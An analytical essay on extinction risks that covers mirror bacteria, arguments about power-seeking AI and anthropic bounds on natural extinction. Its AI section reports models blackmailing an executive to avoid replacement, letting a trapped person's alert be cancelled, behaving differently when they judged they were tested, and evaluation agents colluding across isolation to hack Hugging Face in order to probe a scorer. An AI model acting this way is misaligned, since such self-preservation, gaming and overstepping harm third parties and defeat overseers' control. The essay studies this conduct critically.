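Scientists discussed mirror life at the Spirit of Asilomar conference in February 2025 and at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June. In February 2026 WHO stated that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm. A month later *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for a global forum to define "red lines" before the technology arrived. In July a RAND strategy recommended that the United States commit never to develop mirror life and work closely with China on shared restraint. Another international conference took place in Singapore on 28 September 2026, according to kz24.news (*Опасность зеркальной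 жизни*, 2026).

Imperiale and Casadevall assessed work on mirror organisms using three questions they had devised for experiments on dangerous viruses: whether the work would solve an important problem, whether suitable experts had weighed it carefully, and whether its risks could be reduced. They found that it failed the first and third. They were glad that the discussion had begun before anyone did a dangerous experiment, whereas the argument over altered influenza viruses started after laboratories had made the viruses.

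Most of these statements add authority to the warning but little new evidence. WHO's account relies heavily on the *Science* article. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund requested the National Academies' workshop, and Sweere works for the fund. It is a non-profit whose advisory committee consists of eleven of the article's authors.

Workshop participants nevertheless disagreed about the threat. One of them, Karl Thompson, said that significant evidence for assessing it was lacking and that views of it varied. Others wanted a research programme to narrow the disagreement between experts. People who disagree about how dangerous mirror bacteria would be can still agree not to make them, because the benefits are modest and a mistake might be permanent.

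### Tests that would create the hazard

Testing the warning directly would mean making a mirror bacterium, putting it in pond water and infecting animals with it. If the warning is right, this experiment would create the danger it was meant to measure. The British roundtable concluded that many of the risks would remain unknown unless mirror life existed.

Sealed laboratories would reduce the danger but not remove it. Cooper and Sweere cite a study of roughly 70 incidents between 1975 and 2016 in which human actions exposed people to high-risk pathogens, most of them by accident. For a germ that could never be recalled, even rare failures matter. Suppose that a laboratory had a one in a thousand chance of an escape each year. If 20 laboratories worked for 50 years, the chance of at least one escape would be

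1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63 per cent. Researchers could make the bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, so that most escapes would come to nothing. But that safeguard could fail through evolution or human error, and someone who knew how to make the organism could leave it out.

Physicists resolved a similar difficulty with colliders by observing that cosmic rays had already produced such collisions many times. Biologists know of no natural equivalent for mirror bacteria. Imperiale and Casadevall point out that about 99 per cent of microbes have never been grown in a laboratory, and that some of these might conceivably be mirror organisms. If mirror life already existed, other life would presumably have adapted to it, and the risk would be smaller. They have no evidence that it exists, and the general view is that it does not.

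Researchers can test whether mirror bacteria could grow on ordinary nutrients more safely, without making a mirror organism, by trying to grow ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients. The two experiments are mirror images, so if ordinary bacteria grow in a mixture of mirror nutrients, mirror bacteria should grow equally well in the corresponding ordinary mixture. Cooper and Sweere recommend this approach. Researchers can also expose immune cells to individual mirror molecules to find out which receptors respond. Scientists at an immunology meeting in April 2026 still listed the receptor response among the main unknowns.

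If such experiments showed that ordinary bacteria starve or are poisoned in a realistic mixture of mirror nutrients, the argument for the warning would fail at its first step. Even if the bacteria grew well, the later steps would still be uncertain, because nobody can make a mirror copy of a whole forest soil or a living animal to test them in.

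## Misaligned AI, from a general argument to tests and incidents

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The idea that such a system could end humanity began as an argument, decades before anyone could build a machine capable enough to make it relevant. Concerns about grey goo and mirror bacteria also began as arguments. But researchers can now test some steps of the AI argument on existing systems that plan and carry out tasks on computers.

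AI could also contribute to a catastrophe by helping people make weapons. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) treats accidents and misuse as a separate route to catastrophe. The argument about misaligned goals is that people could lose control of a machine that nobody meant to be dangerous.

### Six steps from capable machines to extinction

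Different writers supplied different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Machines could surpass humans. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could do so again and again, and quickly leave people far behind.
2. Intelligence and goals can vary independently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis in 2012. On this view a machine could be as intelligent as you like and still aim only to make paperclips.
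3. Developers may fail to give a machine the goals they intend. Swoboda and colleagues compare them to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he could not eat.
4. Many different goals favour the same intermediate steps. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 argued that almost any goal is easier to reach for a machine that stays switched on, keeps its goal and controls more resources. Bostrom named this instrumental convergence.
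5. A sufficiently capable machine would therefore resist correction, and it would succeed.
6. Once people had lost control, they would all die, because the machine would use up what they need to live or remove them as an obstacle.

Some well-known versions of the argument stop short of extinction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 version ends with the permanent "disempowerment" of humanity, which he counts as an existential catastrophe. People could lose all influence over the future and still be alive, so a further argument is needed to get from disempowerment to extinction.

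In this literature, a "goal" is an outcome that a system's choices tend to bring about, whether or not the system has feelings. The word still assumes something about how the system works. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks why a machine could not play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without having any desires. Like most participants in the debate, he sets the question aside and assumes that such a machine would have them.

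The claim that machines could surpass humans has the same kind of support as Drexler's claim about replicators. Brains show that matter can be arranged to think, and no known law of nature limits intelligence to the human level. Good's claim that machines would rapidly improve themselves is an additional one, which the argument doesn't need if machines become capable enough more slowly.

The orthogonality thesis is that a very intelligent machine could have a strange goal, which doesn't mean that it probably would. Gallow points out that a machine trained for a particular task may be more likely to acquire the goal of doing that task than any other goal it could have had.

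*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) collects direct evidence that developers sometimes fail to instil the goals they intend. In one example, researchers chose the wrong reward. They rewarded a simulated agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, the reward was reasonable but the agent learned the wrong goal from it. Trained in a setting where keys were scarce, it learned to open chests with them, but when it met plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

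These were small systems in artificial worlds, and their errors harmed nobody. Thorstad observes that a machine would count as misaligned if it placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. The argument requires errors so large that the machine would accept the loss of humanity's future in pursuit of its goals.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Omohundro and Bostrom supported the claim about common intermediate steps with examples and informal reasoning. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed a mathematical theory of it using Markov decision processes. In these simple models of choice, the world has a finite number of states, each with a reward, and each action moves the agent from one state to another. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the largest possible total reward. A number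 γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

Turner and colleagues defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts it because the agent receives it whatever it does next. E is the average over many possible ways of assigning rewards to states, and the factor in front converts a total into a rate per step.

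Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there for ever and collects 1/2 per step on average, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will choose the better one. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so that agent's power is 2/3. With 99 states to choose from, its power would be 0.99. Power in this sense measures how many useful options an agent has, whatever its goal.

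The theorem concerns what is optimal for "most" rewards, in a precise sense. Suppose one action leads to a larger set of options than another, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. Then, under certain conditions, if any assignment of rewards to states is shuffled in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

To see why, suppose a very patient agent can end up in one of three states, one of which is shutdown, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to assign the rewards. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and one of the other states gets it in four. With 99 alternatives, shutdown would get the highest reward in only one of every hundred assignments. Turner and colleagues concluded that patient optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance,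 most ways of assigning rewards favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's actual score.

The result is not true by definition. In another of the paper's examples, one route leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3, but the second route is optimal for two-thirds of the random rewards because going through the more powerful state would be a detour.

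The proof covers only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and in most real tasks some information is hidden. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the requirement that policies be optimal, and found similar tendencies in a wide range of decision procedures that can be made to pursue different outcomes by changing a setting. Neither paper proves that a machine would take resources from people. Turner and colleagues offered that as a conjecture, and wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power.

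### Why counting goals is not enough

Thorstad separates three claims that writers on the subject often conflate. The first is that power would help an agent achieve most goals. The second, which is stronger, is that intelligent agents are likely to pursue power. The argument for catastrophe requires the third and strongest, that intelligent agents are likely to pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

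He argues that the theorem does not show that an AI would try to take over the world, which is different from avoiding shutdown. "Power" in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's own goals, and an agent whose goal was to help people would have reason to seek that too.

In his most inventive objection, he replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can only count sheep and from which it can never return. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most rewards favour entering Dreamland. Either developers could make powerful machines safe by offering them enough such states, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same. If it would, we can infer little about what the agent will do from the number of states.

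This is a serious difficulty because people have to choose how to divide the world into states. They could count being switched off as one state or as a million, and the proportion of goals that favour avoiding it depends on that choice.

Thorstad also doubts that shuffled rewards reveal much about a trained machine, and he uses himself as an example. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. One could list dozens of crimes he might commit and shuffle his values so that most versions of him prefer one of those crimes to helping her, but the length of the list does not make him more likely to be a criminal. Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They noted that some rewards are more likely than others because designers try to choose good ones, but they thought it might still be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

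The comparison with Thorstad's own values assumes that training a machine works roughly as well as bringing up a child, which people who fear misalignment deny. His objections show that the theorem cannot establish what machines will be like, but not that training will give them scruples.

### If a machine's desires were random

Gallow starts from an assumption more favorable to the argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. He asks which choices would then be more likely, and finds three biases. The agent would tend to prefer acts that leave less to chance, to preserve its existing desires, and to make choices that allow more choices later.

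The third is easiest to see in a game in which the agent is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when it takes one. If there are ten prizes and the agent's desires are random, there is only a one in ten chance that it likes the first prize best, so it will usually wait.

Gallow shows that a preference for later choices can conflict with a preference for survival. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one in six chance of killing it. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so, other things being equal, the bias favours playing. The bias also doesn't obviously favour a world without people, because agents force decisions on one another, and an agent left alone might have fewer choices to make.

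Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500 million than 456,034, but is not likely to say either. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

Gallow considers preserving one's desires the most plausible of Bostrom's proposed intermediate goals. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that an agent can be perfectly rational about means and ends without preserving its goals.

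The argument looks stronger for a machine that is already very powerful. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a common intermediate goal. But it concludes that the claim may be of limited use for prediction, because without knowing an agent's goals, we often cannot say which of two options gives it more power. The claim is more useful for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which are also the ones people worry about most.

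*Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book about the danger of misaligned AI, attributes that danger to indifference rather than malice. Drivers going to many different places all stop for fuel, and a machine with an odd goal might similarly take resources that people need. Whether it would take them depends on what else it values and what it would lose by doing so. Rationality alone does not settle either question, so the argument also needs evidence about the goals that training produces.

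### Models that leave out what matters

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, doubt that anyone could produce a better theorem, one about a more realistic model. They consider an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Their version states that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether this is true, but ask what a model would have to contain before it could help us find out.

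They explain the method with a hypothetical argument that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model does not have to be accurate to test that argument, but it must at least include a Moon that moves. Similarly, a model must meet several conditions to test the argument about AI.

- The things people care about must be made of smaller parts. If the agent simply has one button marked "help" and another marked "harm", the model has assumed away the difficulty of specifying a goal.
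- The agent must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything in its surroundings.
- Extinction must be a possible outcome.
- The agent must have some way around restrictions, such as acting through others, copying itself, tampering with the restriction or using effects its designers did not foresee.

The modeller must also have tried to represent reality. A rigorous proof further requires that experts can find the agent's best strategies and show that they are the best. The real world meets every condition except this one. Experts can do this for some simple decision processes, but these usually fail the other conditions. For example, the rooms and shutdown state that Turner and colleagues used to illustrate their theorem contain no people, so nothing that happens there could represent extinction.

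Each condition makes a model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that no model could meet all the conditions and still be solvable. Experiments with increasingly powerful machines might create the danger they were meant to measure, as making a mirror bacterium might. If both suspicions are right, extinction by AI could be "invisible" to present scientific methods, whether or not the risk is real.

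That conclusion is unnecessarily pessimistic. Nobody can solve the equations for the Earth's atmosphere exactly either, but researchers learned a good deal about nuclear winter by simulating parts of the chain of events and checking the results against observations of fires and volcanic eruptions. Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that a model without exact solutions could still be used for experiments, and that parts of the question could be studied separately. Their analysis is most useful as a warning against treating a proof about a small model as a proof about the world. It is also not evidence that the danger is real, since being hard to test does not make a hypothesis more probable.

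### Working backwards from everyone's death

Most versions of the argument start with an AI system and reason towards extinction. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study for RAND, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon instead started with three ways in which people might conceivably die out (nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate) and asked what an AI system would have to do for each to kill everybody.

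They did not expect even a full nuclear war to cause extinction, for much the same reasons that make it doubtful nuclear winter would. They found disease harder to dismiss, but a plague that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would still leave 800,000. Deliberate and extreme warming could in principle leave no habitable refuge, but it would require industry on an enormous scale, which people would have time to notice and resist.

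The RAND team could not describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, but they could not rule one out. They identified four things a system would need: the aim of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance. The last is necessary because a machine that killed the people who run power stations and make computer chips would soon stop working unless it could replace them.

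The disagreement over whether a machine would have to aim at extinction, or whether indifference is enough, is about how powerful the machine is. If it can start a disaster but not control what follows, scattered survivors will probably remain unless something keeps hunting them. If it can turn most of the planet's land and sunlight to its own purposes, people might die as a side effect, as animals do when a forest becomes a field. The RAND team studied three fairly definite routes to extinction, so their result is mainly evidence against extinction by the less powerful machine. Nobody has shown how a real system would get from the first level of power to the second.

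Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint from October, ask for separate evidence at every step. A dangerous process would have to have serious effects in the world, spread, escape attempts to stop it and cause a catastrophe across civilisation. Survival or recovery would then have to fail as well. They write the total probability of a permanent disaster as

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

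C is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, E is the permanent outcome, and Q is the chance of avoiding E if C happens. The last term in the formula covers outcomes that happen without a sudden catastrophe, such as a gradual and irreversible transfer of authority to machines.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, but invented figures show why the middle factor matters. If E means only extinction, the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe is 10 per cent, and humanity would survive 99 such catastrophes out of 100, then the first term is 0.1 per cent. Somebody who gave humanity an even chance of surviving such a catastrophe would get 5 per cent. Two people who agree on the chance of catastrophe could therefore differ fiftyfold on the chance that it happens and causes extinction. The difficulty of assigning such numbers without past cases is not unique to AI.

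The preprint contains no new experiments. It suggests measuring how often people detect dangerous behaviour in time, how often they stop it, and how well essential services recover from a disruption. Researchers have begun to gather evidence about behaviour and control, but none of the tests or incidents described below provides evidence about whether loss of control would lead to extinction.

### Blackmail in an imaginary company

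In June 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 language models from several developers. The researchers gave each model a harmless business goal in an imaginary company, where it could read and send email without human approval. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the company's email that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon.

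Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The researchers varied whether the model was threatened with replacement and whether its assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction. Either condition alone could produce harmful behaviour, which almost disappeared when neither was present.

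The results fit Omohundro's prediction that many goals would lead an AI to protect itself. The researchers had not told the models to protect themselves, yet the models acted to avoid being replaced, and some wrote in their reasoning that replacement would prevent them from pursuing their assigned goal. But language models learn from human writing, which includes stories about machines that fight for survival. A model could behave the same way by imitating those stories, and the blackmail rates are consistent with both explanations.

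The study also bears on whether training gives machines the goals that developers intend. Thorstad argues that language models understand morality too well to make the crude mistakes of simpler systems. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence trying to cure cancer, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is weak evidence of how a model would act, because some models in Anthropic's tests acknowledged that blackmail was wrong and then used it anyway.

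Thorstad's broader point still holds. Blackmailing one executive to keep a job is very far from disempowering humanity. In a more extreme version of the test, a model could cancel the emergency alert for an executive trapped in a room with too little oxygen, and a majority of the models did so in at least some runs. Even then, the model only had to make one choice that the researchers had set up for it. The test did not measure whether a model could plan and carry out a larger attack against people trying to stop it.

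The researchers designed the situation to produce these high rates. They put the secret and the threat close together in a small set of messages and closed off most of the milder responses. Anthropic acknowledged this, and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. It also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The difference could mean that models behave better when they judge that they are being tested, in which case tests would make them look safer than they are. Some other difference between the runs could also have affected both what the model wrote about the situation and whether it blackmailed the executive.

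In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research of this kind with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Some researchers believed that chimpanzees were forming sentences in sign language, until closer study of the recordings suggested that the animals were often responding to their teachers' prompts. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in studies of AI "scheming": reliance on striking anecdotes, too few control conditions, loose definitions, and contrived settings that invite the behaviour the researchers are looking for. They also objected to describing a model's output in words such as "wants" and "intends" without good grounds.

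Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Anthropic's study, which used many runs, several models and a control, but the complaint about contrived settings applies fully. The 96 per cent rate comes from one scenario and can't be converted into the chance that a model will blackmail somebody at work. To estimate that chance, researchers need either more realistic tests or evidence from real events. Summerfield and colleagues wanted the research to continue with better experiments.

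### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models were being tested on their cybersecurity skills when they broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them. In August, it published the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

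METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour separately and reported on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

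If METR is right, the incident supports the claim that developers can fail to specify what they want. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill, but the agents directed much of their effort at the measuring process, as the simulated gardener had done by covering its head. This time, the agents' actions affected a company outside the test.

The incident is also a small but real example of how an ordinary goal can favour a harmful intermediate step such as seizing resources. Access to another company's systems was useful for learning about a score, and hundreds of agents pursued it although nobody had asked them to attack that company. The incident is weaker evidence of a general drive for power. The evaluation had assigned the agents hacking tasks, so breaking into systems was close to what they had been asked to do, and an agent assigned to write legal summaries might never attempt it. METR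 also had to infer the agents' purposes from their actions and writing, which can be an incomplete or misleading record of why a model acts as it does.

Summerfield's objection to contrived settings is weaker here, because the researchers had not written a story in which attacking Hugging Face was the obvious move, and the victim was real. But we cannot infer from one incident how often such incidents happen, or how agents behave in the far more numerous tasks that never become news.

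OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible only a week after the attack ended, and this delay is the most telling evidence from the attack for the claim that a machine could escape control. The agents had also communicated on a large scale despite measures meant to keep them apart. People lost track of what their machines were doing even though the machines were not superintelligent. Yet the agents still depended on computers, electricity and maintenance that people supplied. The attack did not test whether they could survive without that support, which is one of the four abilities that the RAND team thought an extinction threat would need.

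## What humanity's survival so far shows

Our species has lived through at least 200,000 years of asteroids, eruptions and disease. It probably would not have survived this long if natural dangers had a high chance of ending it in any given year. We can therefore put an upper limit on our estimate of the total risk from all natural causes, including any that nobody has thought of.

### Turning years into an upper bound

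Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assumed that natural extinction has the same chance p in every year. The chance of surviving t years is then

P(survival) = (1 − p)ᵗ

They assumed that humanity had survived for 200,000 years, roughly the age of anatomically modern fossils from Ethiopia. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of lasting that long would be about 6 in 10 million, so they considered a higher rate almost impossible. If it were 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in ten, so they considered a higher rate unlikely.

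A longer record of survival gives a tighter bound. Counting from fossils found in Morocco, which are about 315,000 years old, lowers the bound from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 137,000. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, which gives a bound of 1 in 870,000 by the same one-in-ten standard. But several species of *Homo* died out during that time, so the survival of the genus is a less direct guide to the risk for a single species.

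An annual extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 is about 1 in 140 over a century, and an annual risk of 1 in 870,000 is about 1 in 8,700. The one-in-ten figure is the chance that humanity would have survived this long if the annual risk were 1 in 87,000, which is different from the chance that the risk is that high. Someone who initially thought annual risks of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 100 million equally likely would, after taking humanity's survival into account, give the higher one a probability of about 9 per cent. If the risk has varied, the calculation limits only its average over the whole period.

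### Histories that nobody could observe

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that we underestimate how often deadly natural disasters happen, because only survivors can study the past. The "shadow" is the set of histories in which disasters left no observers.

In their simplest model, a catastrophe has probability P of happening in some period, and observers survive it with probability Q. Suppose P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets like ours. On 500 of them nothing happens, and all 500 have observers at the end. The other 500 suffer the catastrophe, and only 50 of those still have observers. Of the 550 planets with observers, 50 have a catastrophe in their past:

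PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 0.09

Observers who took this share as the probability of a catastrophe would underestimate that probability by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows as Q shrinks.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gave a partial answer by supposing that after humans appeared, some further step, such as the development of language or science, had to happen before anyone could study the past. Suppose that this step takes a million years on average but can come early by luck, and that humans typically die out within 1,000 years. The few populations that reach the step will mostly do so in about 1,000 years, so they will look back on a short past. A past of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence against high extinction rates. When the step was a single random event, correcting for the bias changed the bounds by less than a factor of two, at worst from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

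This answer fails if the step always takes nearly 200,000 years, because then all observers would find a long past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought such a fixed schedule implausible because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

### Is survival itself evidence?

Thomas (2024) argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that no correction is needed. As Ćirković and colleagues calculated, survivors will tend to find fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest. But their survival is also evidence that disasters are rare, and the two effects cancel.

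Suppose that each supereruption leaves a 0.1 chance of survival, and that people find that exactly one happened in the past 11 million years. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each million-year period is 1/2 or 1/11.

| | Chance of eruption 1/2 | Chance of eruption 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 11 periods | 0.0014 | 0.39 |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 0.39 | 0.10 |
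| Product | 0.0005 | 0.039 |

The second row alone favours the higher rate by about four to one, but the product favours the lower rate by about 72 to one. Eruptions that never kill anybody would give exactly the same result, as would a coin that lands heads once in 11 tosses. Thomas concluded that the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true one, provided the record is long enough.

Thomas also imagined a Martian who studies the Earth's history. Her existence does not depend on our survival, so she has no reason to correct for a selection effect, and she would treat our long past as evidence that the Earth is fairly safe. We have the same evidence, except that we also know we are the Earthlings. He saw no reason for that to change the estimate. On his view, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did not need to correct for the selection effect, and Tegmark and Bostrom did not need to use the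 Earth's formation date to put an upper limit on the risk from colliders.

The two sides disagree about whether to take the existence of observers for granted. Thomas compares two studies of diet. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat Mediterranean food, their long lives are no evidence for the diet, because he would have found centenarians even if the diet had no effect. If he chose ten people at random when they were young and all of them reached 100, their survival would be good evidence. Ćirković and colleagues treat us like the centenarians in the first study, while Thomas thinks our survival is evidence, like that of the people in the second.

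Thomas has the stronger case, because someone estimating a risk should use everything they know, and we know that the Earth has survived. But he accepts that his treatment of chance and personal identity is controversial. The dispute matters little for the bound on natural extinction unless observers can appear only after a long and nearly fixed delay. It matters much more for vacuum decay and other events that nobody could survive, because Ćirković and colleagues would give the Earth's survival no weight as evidence about the risk of such events.

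*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* reaches a conclusion like Thomas's from a different starting point, the self-sampling assumption, which says that people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all observers. In the paper's example, one kind of world had a 1 per cent chance of getting through the Cold War without nuclear extinction, and another had a 90 per cent chance. Someone who thought the two kinds equally likely before learning that humanity had survived the Cold War would then put the chance of living in the dangerous kind at 1.1 per cent.

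### Craters on the Moon and other outside evidence

Researchers can avoid much of the argument by using evidence that would exist whether or not humans had survived. An asteroid that hits the Moon does not kill anyone on Earth, and the Moon has so little erosion that its craters last for billions of years. According to Ćirković and colleagues, however, scientists cannot precisely date large numbers of lunar craters, and most of the biggest come from an unusually heavy bombardment about 4 billion years ago, which is a poor guide to more recent times. Telescope surveys avoid both problems by counting today's asteroids.

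Astronomers can similarly estimate how often stars explode by observing other galaxies. For supereruptions, Ćirković and colleagues had to rely on the Earth's record, and they described the Toba eruption as perhaps the one catastrophe that almost ended humanity. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested that idea by looking at other apes, which did not have to survive for humans to exist. If humans had survived Toba only by extraordinary luck, many of those species should have died out or nearly died out. Most show no population bottleneck at that time, though eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans may be exceptions.

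Fossils of other mammals provide a broader check. The highest estimated extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 per million species per year, or about 1 in 560,000 per year for each species. The median species in the human family lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. These figures are well within the bounds from our 200,000-year record. They are also close to the 1 in 870,000 bound from the genus *Homo*, so if we resemble those species, the natural risk may not be far below that limit. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most of those species were, which should make us safer.

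### New weaknesses and new dangers

Baum (2023), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, objected that deep history is a poor guide to how a modern society would cope with a natural disaster. In 1859 a solar storm disrupted telegraphs. Estimates of the frequency of such storms range from once a century to once every 500 years, so early humans lived through hundreds of them without harm. A similar storm today could damage power networks and satellites, and there is evidence of stronger ones in 660 BC, AD 775 and AD 994.

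Disease raises a similar problem. A deadly infection might once have killed a single isolated group and left no trace for archaeologists, whereas travellers could now carry it around the world. Baum correctly concluded that the historical record is compatible even with a high risk of extinction from natural pandemics today, but this compatibility is not evidence that the risk is high.

Most of Baum's examples are better reasons to fear the collapse of civilisation than to fear extinction. If a solar storm destroyed every power grid, billions of people might be in danger, but humans lived without electricity for almost all of their history. Collapse would lead to extinction only if the survivors could not feed themselves. Baum imagines a future in which nobody practises subsistence farming and a disaster makes it the only way to live, but many people still farm that way.

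Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern conditions can make natural hazards worse. They calculate that for a natural disease to carry a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of extinction, modern life would need to have raised the risk by a factor of between 14 and 870, depending on which upper bound on the natural risk is used. Most of the danger would then come from human activity. Baum draws a similar conclusion and thinks there is a case for no longer separating natural risks from human-made ones.

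Humanity's long survival sets no such limit on the risk from new technologies, because our ancestors never faced them. There is no record for mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist, and people have lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 years. With the same formula and the same one-in-ten standard, those 81 years rule out only an annual extinction risk above about 1 in 36. Nobody thinks the risk from nuclear weapons is nearly that high, but the reasons come mostly from studies of war and climate rather than from the length of the record.

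Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made risks are greater than natural ones. They illustrate this with President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest bound on natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption that cannot be tested against any survival record.

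### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument gives a probability of human extinction without relying on any particular cause. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived it, and Richard Gott and the philosopher John Leslie developed it in the 1990s. Bostrom's essay *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* introduces it with two urns. One contains ten numbered balls and the other a million, and you do not know which is which. Suppose you draw ball number 7 from one of them. The chance of that is one in ten for the small urn and one in a million for the large one, so the draw favours the small urn by 100,000 to one.

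The argument treats your place in the order of human births as a numbered ball. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* puts it at about 60 billion. If N people will ever live, and you reason as if you were a random one of them, then

P(your birth rank | N) = 1 / N

for any N at least as large as your rank. Suppose that, from what you know of asteroids, wars and other dangers, you think there is a 5 per cent chance that only 200 billion people will ever live and a 95 per cent chance that 200 trillion will. Your rank is a thousand times more likely if the total is 200 billion, so the probability of the smaller total becomes

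(0.05 × 1,000) / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95) ≈ 0.98

The probability of the smaller total has risen from 5 per cent to 98 per cent. Even the smaller total would not make extinction imminent, since at about 130 million births a year the remaining 140 billion people would take roughly a thousand years to be born. But the argument is insensitive to evidence about actual dangers. If better surveys and treaties reduced the initial 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the result would still be about 91 per cent. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses a version of the argument to conclude that the annual risk of global catastrophe is above 0.2 per cent, which would add up to about 18 per cent over a century.

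The main objection is that a world with more people gives you more chances to exist. In the example, the larger total contains a thousand times as many people. If your existence makes that total a thousand times more credible, this cancels the effect of your birth rank and the probability returns to 5 per cent. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* lists a proof that the two effects cancel exactly. Philosophers call the premise that your existence favours larger populations the self-indication assumption. Awkwardly, it also favours any theory on which the universe contains more observers, before anyone has looked for them. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* finds the arguments for the assumption flawed or inconclusive, and *Apocalypse Now?* denies that it defeats the doomsday argument once we allow for observers elsewhere in the universe.

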